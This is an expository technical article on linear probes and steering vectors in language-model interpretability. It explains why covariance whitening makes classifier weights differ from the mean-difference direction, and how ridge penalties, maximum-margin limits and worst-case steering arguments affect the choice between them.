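# Covariance whitening and why the direction that best detects a concept differs from the direction that changes it

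## Two uses of a concept direction: detecting and changing

Covariance whitening is a linear change of coordinates that makes an elongated cloud of data points round. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often represent a concept, such as truth or positive sentiment, by a single direction. They commonly find this direction either by training a classifier or by subtracting one average from another. Training a classifier in effect whitens the data, while subtraction does not, so the two methods generally give different directions. One may then be better for recognising the concept and the other for changing it.

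Most of this work concerns language models. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model produces a list of numbers called the *activation*, written x. The list has several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model, so we can think of x as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Looking for a concept in such a list relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features of their input as directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a weighted sum, x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is an arrow of length one for a feature and each a is how strongly that feature is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, repeat the classic example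 from word vectors: "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same gender arrow leads from the first word of each pair to the second. A single arrow can't represent every concept, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

Researchers use labelled examples to find a concept direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote short true and false statements from a template ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), ran them through language models and recorded the activation at the closing punctuation mark. The *mean difference*, δ, is the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones. Researchers can also train a *logistic probe*, a linear classifier, and use its weights w as the direction. Training adjusts the weights so that the classifier's probabilities match the labels as closely as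 possible.

### Scoring an activation and moving it

Detection computes a single score for an activation x by taking its inner product with the weights w, wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and a high score means that the concept is probably present. Steering replaces x with x + αv while the model is running, where v is a vector and α is the strength, and the remaining layers then use the new activation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe a steering direction as a displacement and a probe as a linear functional, meaning a function that turns an activation into a score.

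In code, w and v are both lists of numbers of the same length, so a programmer can easily use one in place of the other. This can cause mistakes because the two change differently when the units change. Suppose a patient is described by blood pressure and age in decades. A displacement might be "five points higher, two decades older", and a scoring function might give one weight to each point of blood pressure and another to each decade of age. If age is recorded in years instead, the age entry of the displacement becomes ten times larger, while the weight on age has to become ten times smaller to keep the scores the same. Someone who had been using a single pair of numbers for both purposes now needs two different pairs, although only the units have changed.

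Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state this in general in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix A sends every activation x to Ax, then a displacement v becomes Av, but a vector of scoring weights w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, because only that choice keeps every score unchanged. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning scoring functions into displacements is consistent under all such changes of coordinates, except the rule that sends everything to zero.

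Converting a scoring function into a displacement requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. An inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. For a given M, the scoring function w corresponds to the displacement M⁻¹w. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix, and the displacement is then w itself. Adding a probe's weights to an activation therefore assumes the ordinary dot product, usually implicitly. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice a "type mismatch" that is valid only where the geometry is Euclidean.

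This does not prove that w is a bad vector to add. Yao and colleagues point out that which changes of coordinates are harmless depends on where in the network they are made. In standard dot-product attention, the mechanism by which token positions exchange information, one can multiply all the "query" vectors by an invertible matrix and all the "key" vectors by its inverse transpose, and the model computes exactly the same function. This can change the angle between two query directions, so that angle is not a property of what the model does. But the substitution does not change the main activations that run from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there. The dot product might be a sensible choice for those activations, but it still needs an argument, and researchers have proposed alternatives, including a "causal inner product" that comes from the model's vocabulary.

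### The shape of the cloud

The patient example is also enough to explain covariance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, in a population where blood pressure tends to rise with age. Each patient can be plotted as a point, with blood pressure on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical axis.

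The *mean* is the average of each coordinate and marks the centre of the cloud. The *variance* of a coordinate is the average squared distance from its mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance. The *covariance* of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. The *covariance matrix*, Σ, has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. In an invented example, blood pressure and age, in suitable units, both have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so the matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The variance along any direction is uᵀΣu, where u is an arrow of length one pointing that way. In the example, the variance is 9 along the diagonal on which both quantities rise and 1 perpendicular to it. The standard deviations are therefore 3 and 1, so the cloud is tilted and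 three times as long as it is wide.

If sick patients have higher blood pressure, pooling all patients counts the gap between the sick and the healthy as part of the spread. The *within-class covariance*, Σ, avoids this by computing each group's covariance around its own mean, then averaging the two matrices in proportion to group size. It measures how much examples with the same label vary.

*Whitening* squeezes the cigar to a third of its length and leaves its width unchanged, which produces a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between its coordinates. With real activations, researchers often have fewer examples than the activation has entries, so the sample has no spread in some directions and whitening would mean dividing by zero. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by adding the same positive constant to the variance in every direction before inverting.

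Whitening also changes angles. Suppose the disease raises blood pressure by one unit and does nothing else, so its arrow is (1, 0). One unit of ageing comes with, on average, a 0.8-unit rise in blood pressure (the covariance of 4 divided by the age variance of 5), so the arrow for ageing is (0.8, 1). The angle between the two arrows is about 51 degrees on the original plot and exactly 90 degrees after whitening. Whether two features are "orthogonal" therefore depends on whether the data has been whitened. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical classifier, makes the same adjustment in its weights, Σ⁻¹δ.

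### Features that get in the way

A *nuisance feature* is any feature other than the concept that varies in the data. In the example, age is an *interfering* nuisance feature because it is statistically independent of the disease, but its arrow is not at right angles to the disease's arrow. A patient's age alone doesn't help a doctor guess who is sick, but it does help when combined with blood pressure, because the doctor can subtract the part of the reading that age accounts for. Haufe and colleagues call such a quantity a suppressor variable, a term from statistics.

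When an arrow v represents a feature, interference from other features can keep v from being the best probe for it. The common intuition is that v must be the best probe because, as one participant in the online discussion *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering* roughly put it, the product of v with itself is as large as it can be. That would be right if nothing else varied. But let x = av + bu, where u is the arrow of a second feature and both arrows have length one. The score vᵀx is then a + b(uᵀv). Unless u and v are orthogonal, the second term varies from example to example for reasons unrelated to the concept, which adds noise to the score. A detector can reduce this noise by tilting away from v.

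A *confounded* feature, by contrast, is correlated with the label in the data at hand. If most photographs of one class carry a watermark and few of the others do, a classifier can do well by detecting the watermark, but it will fail on photographs from elsewhere. Text can contain confounded features too. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building steering vectors automatically, warns that contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format. Marks and Tegmark give a subtler example. True statements about cities pair names that belong together, such as "Beijing" and "China", so a direction that seems to represent truth might instead represent close association. Inserting "not" into the statements breaks this correlation, because the true ones then pair names that do not belong together.

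Sick and healthy patients have the same average age, so age cancels out of the mean difference, up to sampling error. The watermark remains in the mean difference no matter how many photographs one collects.

### Two meanings of "causal"

Researchers in this area often call one direction more "causal" than another, but they use the word in two different senses. Neuroscientists faced the same ambiguity earlier. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes experiments in which a stimulus produces brain activity from experiments in which brain activity precedes a response. A language model involves both steps, since text produces an activation and the activation then produces output.

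In the first half, the causal question is how changing the concept changes the activation. To answer it, we take two inputs that differ only in the concept and subtract one activation from the other. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses such pairs to define a *concept direction*, which from here on means the displacement of the activation when only the concept changes. The disease's arrow (1, 0) is an example.

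Class averages estimate such a displacement directly when the experimenter controls the concept and randomises everything else, but classifier weights do not necessarily do so. Weichwald and colleagues show this with a diagram in which a stimulus affects one measurement, and a second measurement, which the stimulus does not affect, also affects the first. The second measurement still helps decode the stimulus, just as age helps the doctor.

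The second question is which pushes on the activation change what the model produces. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to tokens that put the concept into words. For refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't". The derivative of that probability with respect to the activation gives how much any small push will raise or lower the expression of the concept. This derivative depends on the activation, so it can differ from one sentence to the next. It is again a scoring function, this time on pushes. Finding the most effective push of a given size requires a way to measure size, so we must again choose an inner product.

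The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that changes it. Suppose an activation has two entries, the concept raises both by one, and later layers use only the first. The concept direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) changes the output as much as adding (1, 1), while adding (0, 1) has no effect, even though the second entry alone detects the concept perfectly.

Some work explicitly separates the two meanings. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study forecasting models. They compare the change that an input difference, for example a steeper trend, produces inside the model with the change that a correct forecast would require. They use "causal" only for the effect of modifying the activation and do not claim that the model uses the resulting directions without intervention. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separately scores the input role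 and the output role of each feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking activations into candidate features. In other work, the reader has to work out which meaning applies. A simulation in which researchers plant a known displacement and try to recover it tests the first. Adding a vector to a running model and measuring its answers tests the second, but success does not show that the vector is the concept direction.

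### The question

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) argue that much interpretability research rests on a "hidden premise" that the direction that detects a behaviour is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that controls it. Wattenberg and Viégas call a failure of this premise a "predict/control discrepancy" and offer a speculative mechanism for it that does not involve covariance. If a layer adds to each token's activation a transformed copy of the previous token's activation, toxicity has two directions, one for the current token and one for the previous token. A probe trained only on texts whose final token is harmless would learn the second direction, while the model's next token might depend mostly on the first.

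The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it for more than one reason. The effect of covariance can be calculated exactly, because the classifier's direction and the mean difference come from the same data and a known matrix connects them. The remaining questions are why these two directions differ and when to use each.

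## Why classifier weights are the mean difference rescaled by the inverse covariance

A detector works well when the scores of the two classes are far apart compared with how much the scores vary inside each class. The statistician Ronald Fisher turned this idea into a formula in 1936. With weights w, the gap between the two average scores is wᵀδ, and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw. Fisher's ratio is

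J(w) = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw).

The numerator is the variance between the classes, up to a constant that depends on their sizes. Doubling w multiplies both numerator and denominator by four, so only the direction of w matters.

At the best direction, the derivative of J with respect to w is zero, which gives Σw = kδ, where k is the scalar (wᵀΣw)/(wᵀδ). Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ gives w = kΣ⁻¹δ. The weights that separate the classes best are therefore, up to scale, the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance. This is the weight vector of linear discriminant analysis, and from here on *discriminant direction* means Σ⁻¹δ.

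Suppose an activation has two entries, with a mean difference δ of (2, 0) and the covariance matrix Σ from the patient example, whose rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5). The inverse matrix has rows (5/9, −4/9) and (−4/9, 5/9), so Σ⁻¹δ = (10/9, −8/9). This points in the direction of (5, −4), which is 39 degrees away from δ. The second entry is useless as a detector on its own because its average is the same in both classes, yet its weight is four fifths as large in magnitude as the first entry's.

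A common measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we randomly draw one example that has the concept and a second that lacks it, the AUROC is the chance that the first gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the first example's score minus the second's is also normally distributed, with mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The AUROC is then Φ(wᵀδ/√(2wᵀΣw)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example, the AUROC is 0.74 for the mean difference and 0.85 for the discriminant direction.

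### Why logistic regression gives the same weights

Fisher's ratio doesn't explain why a logistic probe should point the same way, so we need an assumption about the data. Suppose each class is Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve), and both classes have the same covariance Σ but different means μ₁ and μ₀. The density at x of a class with mean μ is then proportional to exp(−½(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)).

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the concept (the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent) is the difference between the two exponents, plus a constant for how common each class is. Both exponents contain the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, so it cancels. What remains is linear in x:

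log-odds = (Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀx + constant.

A logistic probe models the log-odds as wᵀx + b, so it can represent the true probabilities, and with unlimited data the best fit recovers them. The weights then equal Σ⁻¹δ in both length and direction. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) gives this derivation for classes centred at μ and −μ. It obtains 2C⁻¹μ, where C is the shared covariance Σ, and this equals Σ⁻¹δ because δ = 2μ. Sadeghi and Becker note that, under these assumptions, the probe's score is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, so no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

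Marks and Tegmark also offer a proof that logistic regression gives Σ⁻¹δ, but it has a gap. They fix the weight vector's length at one and then whiten the data, which changes lengths and so changes the constraint. Fixing the length acts like a penalty on length, so the optimum is generally (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ for some number c, where I is the identity matrix. Their conclusion is still right without the constraint, which the log-odds argument doesn't use.

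### Least squares and the total covariance

Least squares is a simpler way to train a linear classifier. It codes the labels as 1 and 0 and chooses w and b to make the average squared error of wᵀx + b as small as possible. The solution is the inverse of the *total* covariance times the covariance between activation and label. The total covariance, Σ_tot, measures spread around the common mean of all the examples, so it includes the gap between the classes:

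Σ_tot = Σ + cδδᵀ.

Here c = π(1−π), where π is the share of examples that have the concept, so c is ¼ for balanced classes. The covariance between activation and label is cδ, so least squares gives a multiple of Σ_tot⁻¹δ, which looks different from Σ⁻¹δ.

It is the same direction. Multiplying Σ_tot by the discriminant direction gives

(Σ + cδδᵀ)Σ⁻¹δ = δ + cδ(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = (1 + cδᵀΣ⁻¹δ)δ,

and the last bracket is only a number. So Σ_tot turns Σ⁻¹δ into a multiple of δ, and its inverse must turn δ into a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. This is a special case of the Sherman–Morrison formula, which Mai and Liao use to make the same point. In the example with balanced classes, Σ_tot has rows (6, 4) and (4, 5), and Σ_tot⁻¹δ = (10/14, −8/14). This again points along (5, −4), and is 9/14 as long as before.

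This derivation doesn't assume that the classes are Gaussian. It also implies that whitening with the covariance of all the activations, ignoring the labels, gives the same classifier direction as whitening with the within-class covariance.

### Whitening, and dividing by the variance

Marks and Tegmark interpret the formula geometrically, in terms of whitening. Let W be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ⁻¹. The whitened activations Wx form a round cloud in each class, and their mean difference is Wδ. For a whitened weight vector u, Fisher's ratio is (uᵀWδ)²/(uᵀu), which is the squared length of Wδ times the squared cosine of the angle between u and Wδ. This ratio is largest when u and Wδ are parallel, so the mean difference is already the best classifier when the clouds are round.

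To use this classifier on the original activations, we rewrite its score in terms of x: (Wδ)ᵀ(Wx) = (WWδ)ᵀx = (Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀx. In the example, W has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying δ = (2, 0) by W once gives the whitened mean difference, (4/3, −2/3). Multiplying by W again gives the discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹δ = (10/9, −8/9).

The directions for detecting and changing a concept differ because scoring vectors and displacements map back to the original space differently. We mapped Wδ back as a scoring vector, which took a second multiplication by W. To map it back as a displacement, we would instead undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹, which returns δ. Whitening the data, taking the mean difference and adding the corresponding displacement to the original activation is therefore the same as steering with the plain mean difference.

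We can also read the formula one axis at a time. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular axes, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the component of δ along each axis by the variance along that axis. In the example, the axes are the two diagonals, with variances 9 and 1, and δ has a component of √2 on each. Dividing by 9 nearly removes the component on the long axis, and dividing by 1 leaves the other as it was. The result mostly follows the short axis. (Whitening divides by the standard deviation, so whitening twice divides by the variance.)

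The classifier weights and the mean difference δ therefore point in the same direction if and only if δ lies along an eigenvector of Σ. This is always true if the cloud is round. Otherwise, it is true only by coincidence or because the network arranges its features that way.

### An interfering feature

Marks and Tegmark describe a situation that could produce the matrix in this example. A model represents truth along one direction, and the statements also vary along the direction of an interfering feature. Logistic regression fails to recover the truth direction, even though no feature is confounded with truth.

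For example, suppose truth lies along (1, 0), and the average true statement is two units from the average false one. The interfering feature lies along (1, 1)/√2 with variance 8, and unrelated noise adds variance 1 in every direction. The within-class covariance is then the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

Scoring with the mean difference uses only the first entry, which changes by 1 for a unit of truth and by 0.71 for a unit of the interfering feature. With weights (5, −4), a unit of truth changes the score by 5 and a unit of the interfering feature still changes it by 0.71, so the interference falls from 71% to 14% of the truth signal. The weights (1, −1) would remove the interference completely, but their AUROC is 0.84, slightly below the 0.85 of the discriminant direction, because they increase the unrelated noise relative to the truth signal.

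Suppose we add the discriminant direction to an activation instead of using it to compute a score. A step of length one along (5, −4) is (0.78, −0.62). Written as a sum of the two features' arrows, this is +1.41 units of truth and −0.88 units of the interfering feature. A step of length one along δ changes truth by 1 and leaves the interfering feature unchanged. The negative weight that cancels interference in a score therefore reduces the interfering feature when we add the discriminant direction to an activation.

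We can't tell from the covariance matrix alone which feature that is. The patient example had the same matrix but a different nuisance arrow, (0.8, 1) for ageing. With that arrow, the same unit step adds 1.28 units of the concept and subtracts 0.62 units of ageing. The classifier weights are the same in both cases, but the side effect of adding them depends on how the network stores its features.

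How often this matters depends on how often features overlap. Marks and Tegmark point to the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space can't hold more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so if the hypothesis is right, some overlap is normal.

They propose keeping δ as the candidate for the truth direction and applying Σ⁻¹ only when classifying. In their experiments, they used the covariance correction when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and plain δ when they came from a different one. The example shows why this is sensible. Suppose the interfering feature doesn't vary in a new dataset, so that only the noise with variance 1 remains. The mean difference then has an AUROC of 0.92, while the old discriminant direction has only 0.87, because it is still tilted to cancel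 variation that is no longer there, which weakens the signal relative to the noise.

### A small but consistent difference

Dividing by the variance can also make the two directions very different without any interference. Suppose the activation's two entries are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 0.0025, and the mean difference is (2, 0.1). The second entry differs between the classes by only 0.1 on average, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so this difference is two standard deviations. The difference in the first entry is only one standard deviation.

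Dividing by the variances gives weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. The AUROC rises from 0.76 with the mean difference to 0.94 with these weights. The weight vector and the mean difference are now 86 degrees apart, nearly perpendicular, although both use the same two class averages and are reasonable summaries of the data.

A step of length one along these weights moves the first entry by about 0.01 and the second by about 1, which is 20 of the second entry's standard deviations and ten times the gap between the classes. This takes the activation far outside the range in the data, and whether it does anything useful depends on the later layers.

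The second entry could represent a faint part of the concept or a confounded feature, such as a slight but very regular difference in punctuation between the two sets of texts. The arithmetic is the same either way. The mean difference includes this entry at its natural size, 0.1 against 2. A classifier enlarges it because even a small difference is reliable evidence about the label when it is very regular.

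### Where trained probes depart from the formula

The log-odds derivation assumed that both classes have the same covariance. If their covariances are Σ₁ and Σ₀, the terms ½xᵀΣ₁⁻¹x and ½xᵀΣ₀⁻¹x no longer cancel. The true log-odds is then a quadratic function of x, so the best boundary is curved and no set of linear weights reproduces the true probabilities. Fisher's ratio and least squares still give Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ averages the two covariances in proportion to class size. Logistic regression fits a linear function to the quadratic log-odds and can give a somewhat different direction. For Gaussian classes, the linear score with the highest AUROC has weights (Σ₁ + Σ₀)⁻¹δ, which treats the two covariances equally regardless of class size. When the classes are balanced, this is the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ.

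A bigger problem is that researchers usually have limited data. Marks and Tegmark's set of negated Spanish–English translations has 354 statements, while each activation has several thousand entries. With so many free weights, some w will almost always classify every training example correctly, making the data *linearly separable*. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains that this happens because one can usually solve for weights that reproduce every label exactly when entries far outnumber examples.

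On separable data, logistic regression has no best solution. Once w classifies every example correctly, doubling w moves every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss, so under gradient descent the weights grow forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w still converges to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This holds from any starting point if the step size is small enough.

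Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training examples to w, with each example's sign set by its label. An example's weight shrinks roughly exponentially as the probe classifies it more confidently. As w gets longer, the least confidently classified examples outweigh the others by a growing factor. In the long run, only the examples nearest the boundary, the *support vectors*, contribute to the direction of w.

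The limit therefore depends on different properties of the data than Σ⁻¹δ does. Moving an example that is far from the boundary changes the class mean and the covariance, but not the maximum-margin direction. Marks and Tegmark state their argument about interfering features in terms of this limit, and a noise-free version of their picture shows how the two directions compare. Let the true statements lie at (1, 0) + t(1, 1) and the false ones at (−1, 0) + t(1, 1), where t is the strength of the interfering feature, so that the two classes are parallel line segments.

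If t runs from −3 to 3, the maximum-margin boundary is parallel to the segments, and the weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees from δ. The discriminant direction, computed with a vanishingly small amount of added noise, is also (1, −1). If t runs only from −0.2 to 0.2, the closest pair of opposite examples differ by (1.6, −0.4), and the maximum-margin direction is 14 degrees from δ, while the discriminant direction stays at 45 degrees. So Marks and Tegmark are right that a logistic probe tilts away from an interfering feature on separable data, but the size of the tilt may not match the formula.

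In practice a probe may never get near the limit. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is now the number of training steps. Between a thousand and a million steps, that distance roughly halves, while the loss falls by a factor of about a thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as the weight vector growing longer while slowly rotating towards the limit.

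A logistic probe that starts from zero weights initially gives every example a probability of one half, so all examples count equally. With balanced classes, the first step of gradient descent is therefore along the mean difference, δ. If the data are separable, the probe's direction then converges to the maximum-margin direction, so the direction a researcher gets depends on when they stop training. Soudry and colleagues prove this limit for plain gradient descent and warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change it.

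### Ridge penalties

Most researchers avoid unbounded weights by adding a *ridge penalty*, a cost proportional to the squared length of w. As this penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of w approaches the same maximum-margin direction, a 2004 result by Rosset and coauthors that Soudry and colleagues cite. A penalty that stays above zero generally gives a different direction.

For least squares we can calculate the effect exactly. The penalty adds a constant λ to the variance in every direction before the inversion, and the direction becomes

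(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

Along each eigenvector, the component of δ now gets divided by its variance plus λ. A very small λ gives the discriminant direction. When λ is much larger than every variance, the division is nearly the same on every axis and the result is the mean difference. The classifier and the mean difference are thus the two ends of a single family. For the example with the interfering feature, the weights are proportional to (5 + λ, −4):

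| λ | Direction | Angle from δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, −4) | 39° | 0.85 |
| 5 | (10, −4) | 22° | 0.81 |
| 15 | (20, −4) | 11° | 0.77 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.74 |

The example with the small but consistent difference is far more sensitive to λ. Its average variance is about 2, and setting λ = 2 lowers the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.76, the value for the mean difference. Even λ = 0.01 lowers it to 0.88, because a penalty that is tiny compared with the average variance can be large compared with a variance of 0.0025. A ridge penalty therefore suppresses low-variance evidence at much smaller values of λ than it takes to affect the correction for a strong interfering feature.

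We therefore can't interpret a value of λ without knowing the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per entry of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so they report λ as a multiple of that average. Later tests measure detection and steering as λ varies.

The ridge penalty also reintroduces the dependence on coordinates described in the previous section. When the coordinates change, the mean difference transforms as a displacement and Σ⁻¹δ transforms as a scoring vector. An intermediate direction in the family generally does neither, because the penalty measures the length of w with the ordinary dot product. Changing the units of one entry can therefore produce a different classifier.

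When there are fewer examples than entries, the training examples of each class don't vary along some directions. As λ shrinks, dividing by it makes the component of δ along those directions so large that the rest becomes negligible. Sadeghi and Becker show that the limit is the part of δ outside the span of the within-class deviations. Every training example in a class then gets the same score, and separation on the training set is perfect. This isn't evidence of a good detector, because the zero variance comes from having too few examples, and new examples will vary in those directions.

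The formula for the ridge family is exact for least squares. For logistic probes it holds on average under conditions given by Mai and Liao, who study two Gaussian classes with the number of examples comparable to the number of dimensions, and any smooth convex loss, including the logistic one. The trained weights then scatter around a multiple of (λI + θC)⁻¹μ, where θ is a positive number that depends on the loss and the data. This belongs to the same family, with λ/θ in place of λ. Mai and Liao extend their error formula to some non-Gaussian data, but they also assume that no direction has variance close to zero, which real activations may not satisfy.

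The random error in the weights matters as much as their average. Mai and Liao's formula implies that, without a penalty, this error has covariance proportional to C⁻¹, so it is largest in the directions where the data vary least. Those are also the directions a classifier amplifies most. They prove that squared loss gives the lowest classification error in their setting, with or without a well-chosen ridge penalty. So, at least for Gaussian classes, a researcher loses no accuracy by computing (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ directly instead of training a logistic probe.

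### From the weights back to the mean difference

Multiplying the classifier's weights, Σ⁻¹δ, by Σ gives back δ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) derived a more general version of this result for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*, and the way the signal shows up in the measurements a *pattern*.

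To find the pattern for a score s = wᵀx, we ask how much each entry of the activation rises, on average, when the score rises by one. Ordinary regression gives the covariance between x and s divided by the variance of s:

a = Σ_tot w / (wᵀΣ_tot w).

Haufe and colleagues prove that only this vector a splits the data, measured from their mean, into a times the score plus a remainder uncorrelated with the score. The denominator is a number, so the pattern points along Σ_tot w. For the discriminant direction, Σ_tot w is a multiple of δ, by the same calculation we used to show that the total and within-class covariances are interchangeable.

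In the example with the interfering feature, multiplying (5, −4) by Σ gives (5·5 − 4·4, 4·5 − 5·4) = (9, 0). Multiplying by the total covariance instead gives (14, 0). Both results point along δ = (2, 0), with zero in the second entry. In the other example, multiplying the weights (0.5, 40) by the variances 4 and 0.0025 gives (2, 0.1). Haufe and colleagues have a similar two-channel example in which the channel with no class difference gets twice the weight of the channel that has one. Multiplying by the covariance removes that weight too.

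Estimating the total covariance doesn't require labels, so someone who has only a published set of discriminant weights and a large sample of unlabelled activations from the same source can recover the mean difference. With labelled activations, subtracting the two class averages is easier and gives the same result.

Multiplying the weights by Σ recovers δ exactly only for the unpenalised discriminant direction. With a ridge penalty, the result is Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, which scales each component of δ by v/(v + λ), where v is the component's variance, and so shrinks the low-variance components most. With λ = 5 in the example, the weights are proportional to (10, −4), and multiplying by Σ gives (34, 20), which is 30 degrees from δ on the side of the interfering feature. As λ grows, the weights approach δ in direction, and multiplying them by Σ gives a direction close to Σδ = (10, 8). This is 39 degrees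 from δ, as far as (5, −4) but on the other side. For a ridge-penalised least-squares classifier, multiplying by Σ + λI instead of Σ recovers δ exactly.

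## The proof that the mean difference is the safest direction to add

Adding a vector to an activation changes a model's behaviour only if the later layers respond to it, and researchers usually don't know what those layers respond to. Marks and Tegmark had changed the behaviour of language models by adding multiples of δ. Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, offered an explanation in a 2023 blog post, *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal*, which proves that δ is the best direction to add when all we know about how the model uses the concept is that it does so linearly and to some effect.

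Suppose the later layers compute a score wᵀx + b, the model's *readout*, from the activation x. We have labelled examples, but we don't know w. Some labels may be wrong, and the model's concept may differ from ours. For example, it may track what most people believe, while our labels mark what is true. Belrose assumes only that the readout is *admissible*, which means that it predicts our labels with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. If half the examples have the concept, the best constant guess under logistic loss is a probability of one half, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

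The proof requires a convex loss, meaning that the loss at an average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. The loss must also be monotonic, so that raising the score never increases the loss on an example with the concept and never decreases it on an example without the concept. Logistic loss meets both conditions.

### What every admissible readout has in common

Theorem 1 states that the weights of an admissible readout always have a positive inner product with the mean difference: wᵀδ > 0.

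To prove it, suppose that wᵀδ is zero or negative. Since wᵀδ is the gap between the two classes' average scores, the examples with the concept then score no higher on average than the examples without it, and the overall average lies between the two. We now change the scores in two steps, neither of which can increase the loss:

1. Replace every score with the average score of its class. By Jensen's inequality, which is the convexity condition applied to averages, this can't increase the loss.
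2. Replace both class averages with the overall average. This raises the scores of the examples with the concept and lowers the others, or leaves them where they were. By monotonicity, it can't increase the loss either.

Every example now has the same score, so the guess is constant. Its loss is at least that of the best constant guess. The original loss was no lower than this, so the readout was not admissible.

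For example, suppose two statements with the concept have scores of 3 and −5, and two without it have scores of 2 and 0. The class averages, −1 and 1, are in the wrong order. The average logistic loss is 1.97. It falls to 1.31 after the first step and to 0.69 after the second, when every score is 0.

Squared error isn't monotonic, because it penalises a score of 3 when the label is 1. The conclusion still holds, because a linear score can have a lower squared error than a constant only if its covariance with the label is positive, and that covariance is a positive multiple of wᵀδ.

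Theorem 2 is the converse. If wᵀδ is positive, then some rescaled score, c·wᵀx + b with c > 0, is admissible. The proof starts from the best constant guess and adds a small multiple c of the score. As c increases from zero, the logistic loss initially changes at a rate of −π(1−π)wᵀδ, where π is the share of examples with the concept. This rate is negative, so a small enough c improves on the constant guess. The rescaling is necessary because a large score that is only slightly informative gives overconfident predictions.

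Belrose states Theorem 2 for every convex monotonic loss, but the proof differentiates the loss, so the loss must be smooth. The hinge loss used by support vector machines has a corner. When one class is much larger than the other, the best constant guess can lie at that corner, and then sometimes no multiple of an informative score improves on that guess. Logistic loss is smooth, so the theorem holds for it.

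We know from the two theorems only that w points into the half of the space on δ's side, and that it could point in any direction within that half.

### The worst case for each direction

Let u be a unit vector that we add to the activation. Adding it changes the score of a readout w by wᵀu. The worst case for u is the lowest value of wᵀu over all admissible readouts. Theorem 3 states that this worst case is highest when u points along δ.

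By Theorem 1, a push along δ raises the score of every admissible readout, and a push along −δ lowers them all. Any other push u has a nonzero part p perpendicular to δ. The weights w = εδ − p, with ε positive and very small, have a positive inner product with δ, so by Theorem 2 some positive multiple of w is admissible. But the inner product of w with u is negative, because the contribution from −p outweighs the contribution from εδ. So u lowers the score of at least one admissible readout.

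Even a small tilt away from δ lowers the score of some possible readout. If δ = (2, 0), a readout can have any weights with a positive first entry, up to scale. A push one degree away from δ, about (1, 0.017), lowers the score of a readout along (0.01, −1).

The original proof lets the perpendicular part of w grow without limit, which would make the worst case infinitely bad. This overstates the worst case, because admissibility depends on the size of w as well as its direction, and a readout with very large perpendicular weights would usually do worse than a constant guess. The conclusion still holds because it depends only on the sign of the worst-case effect.

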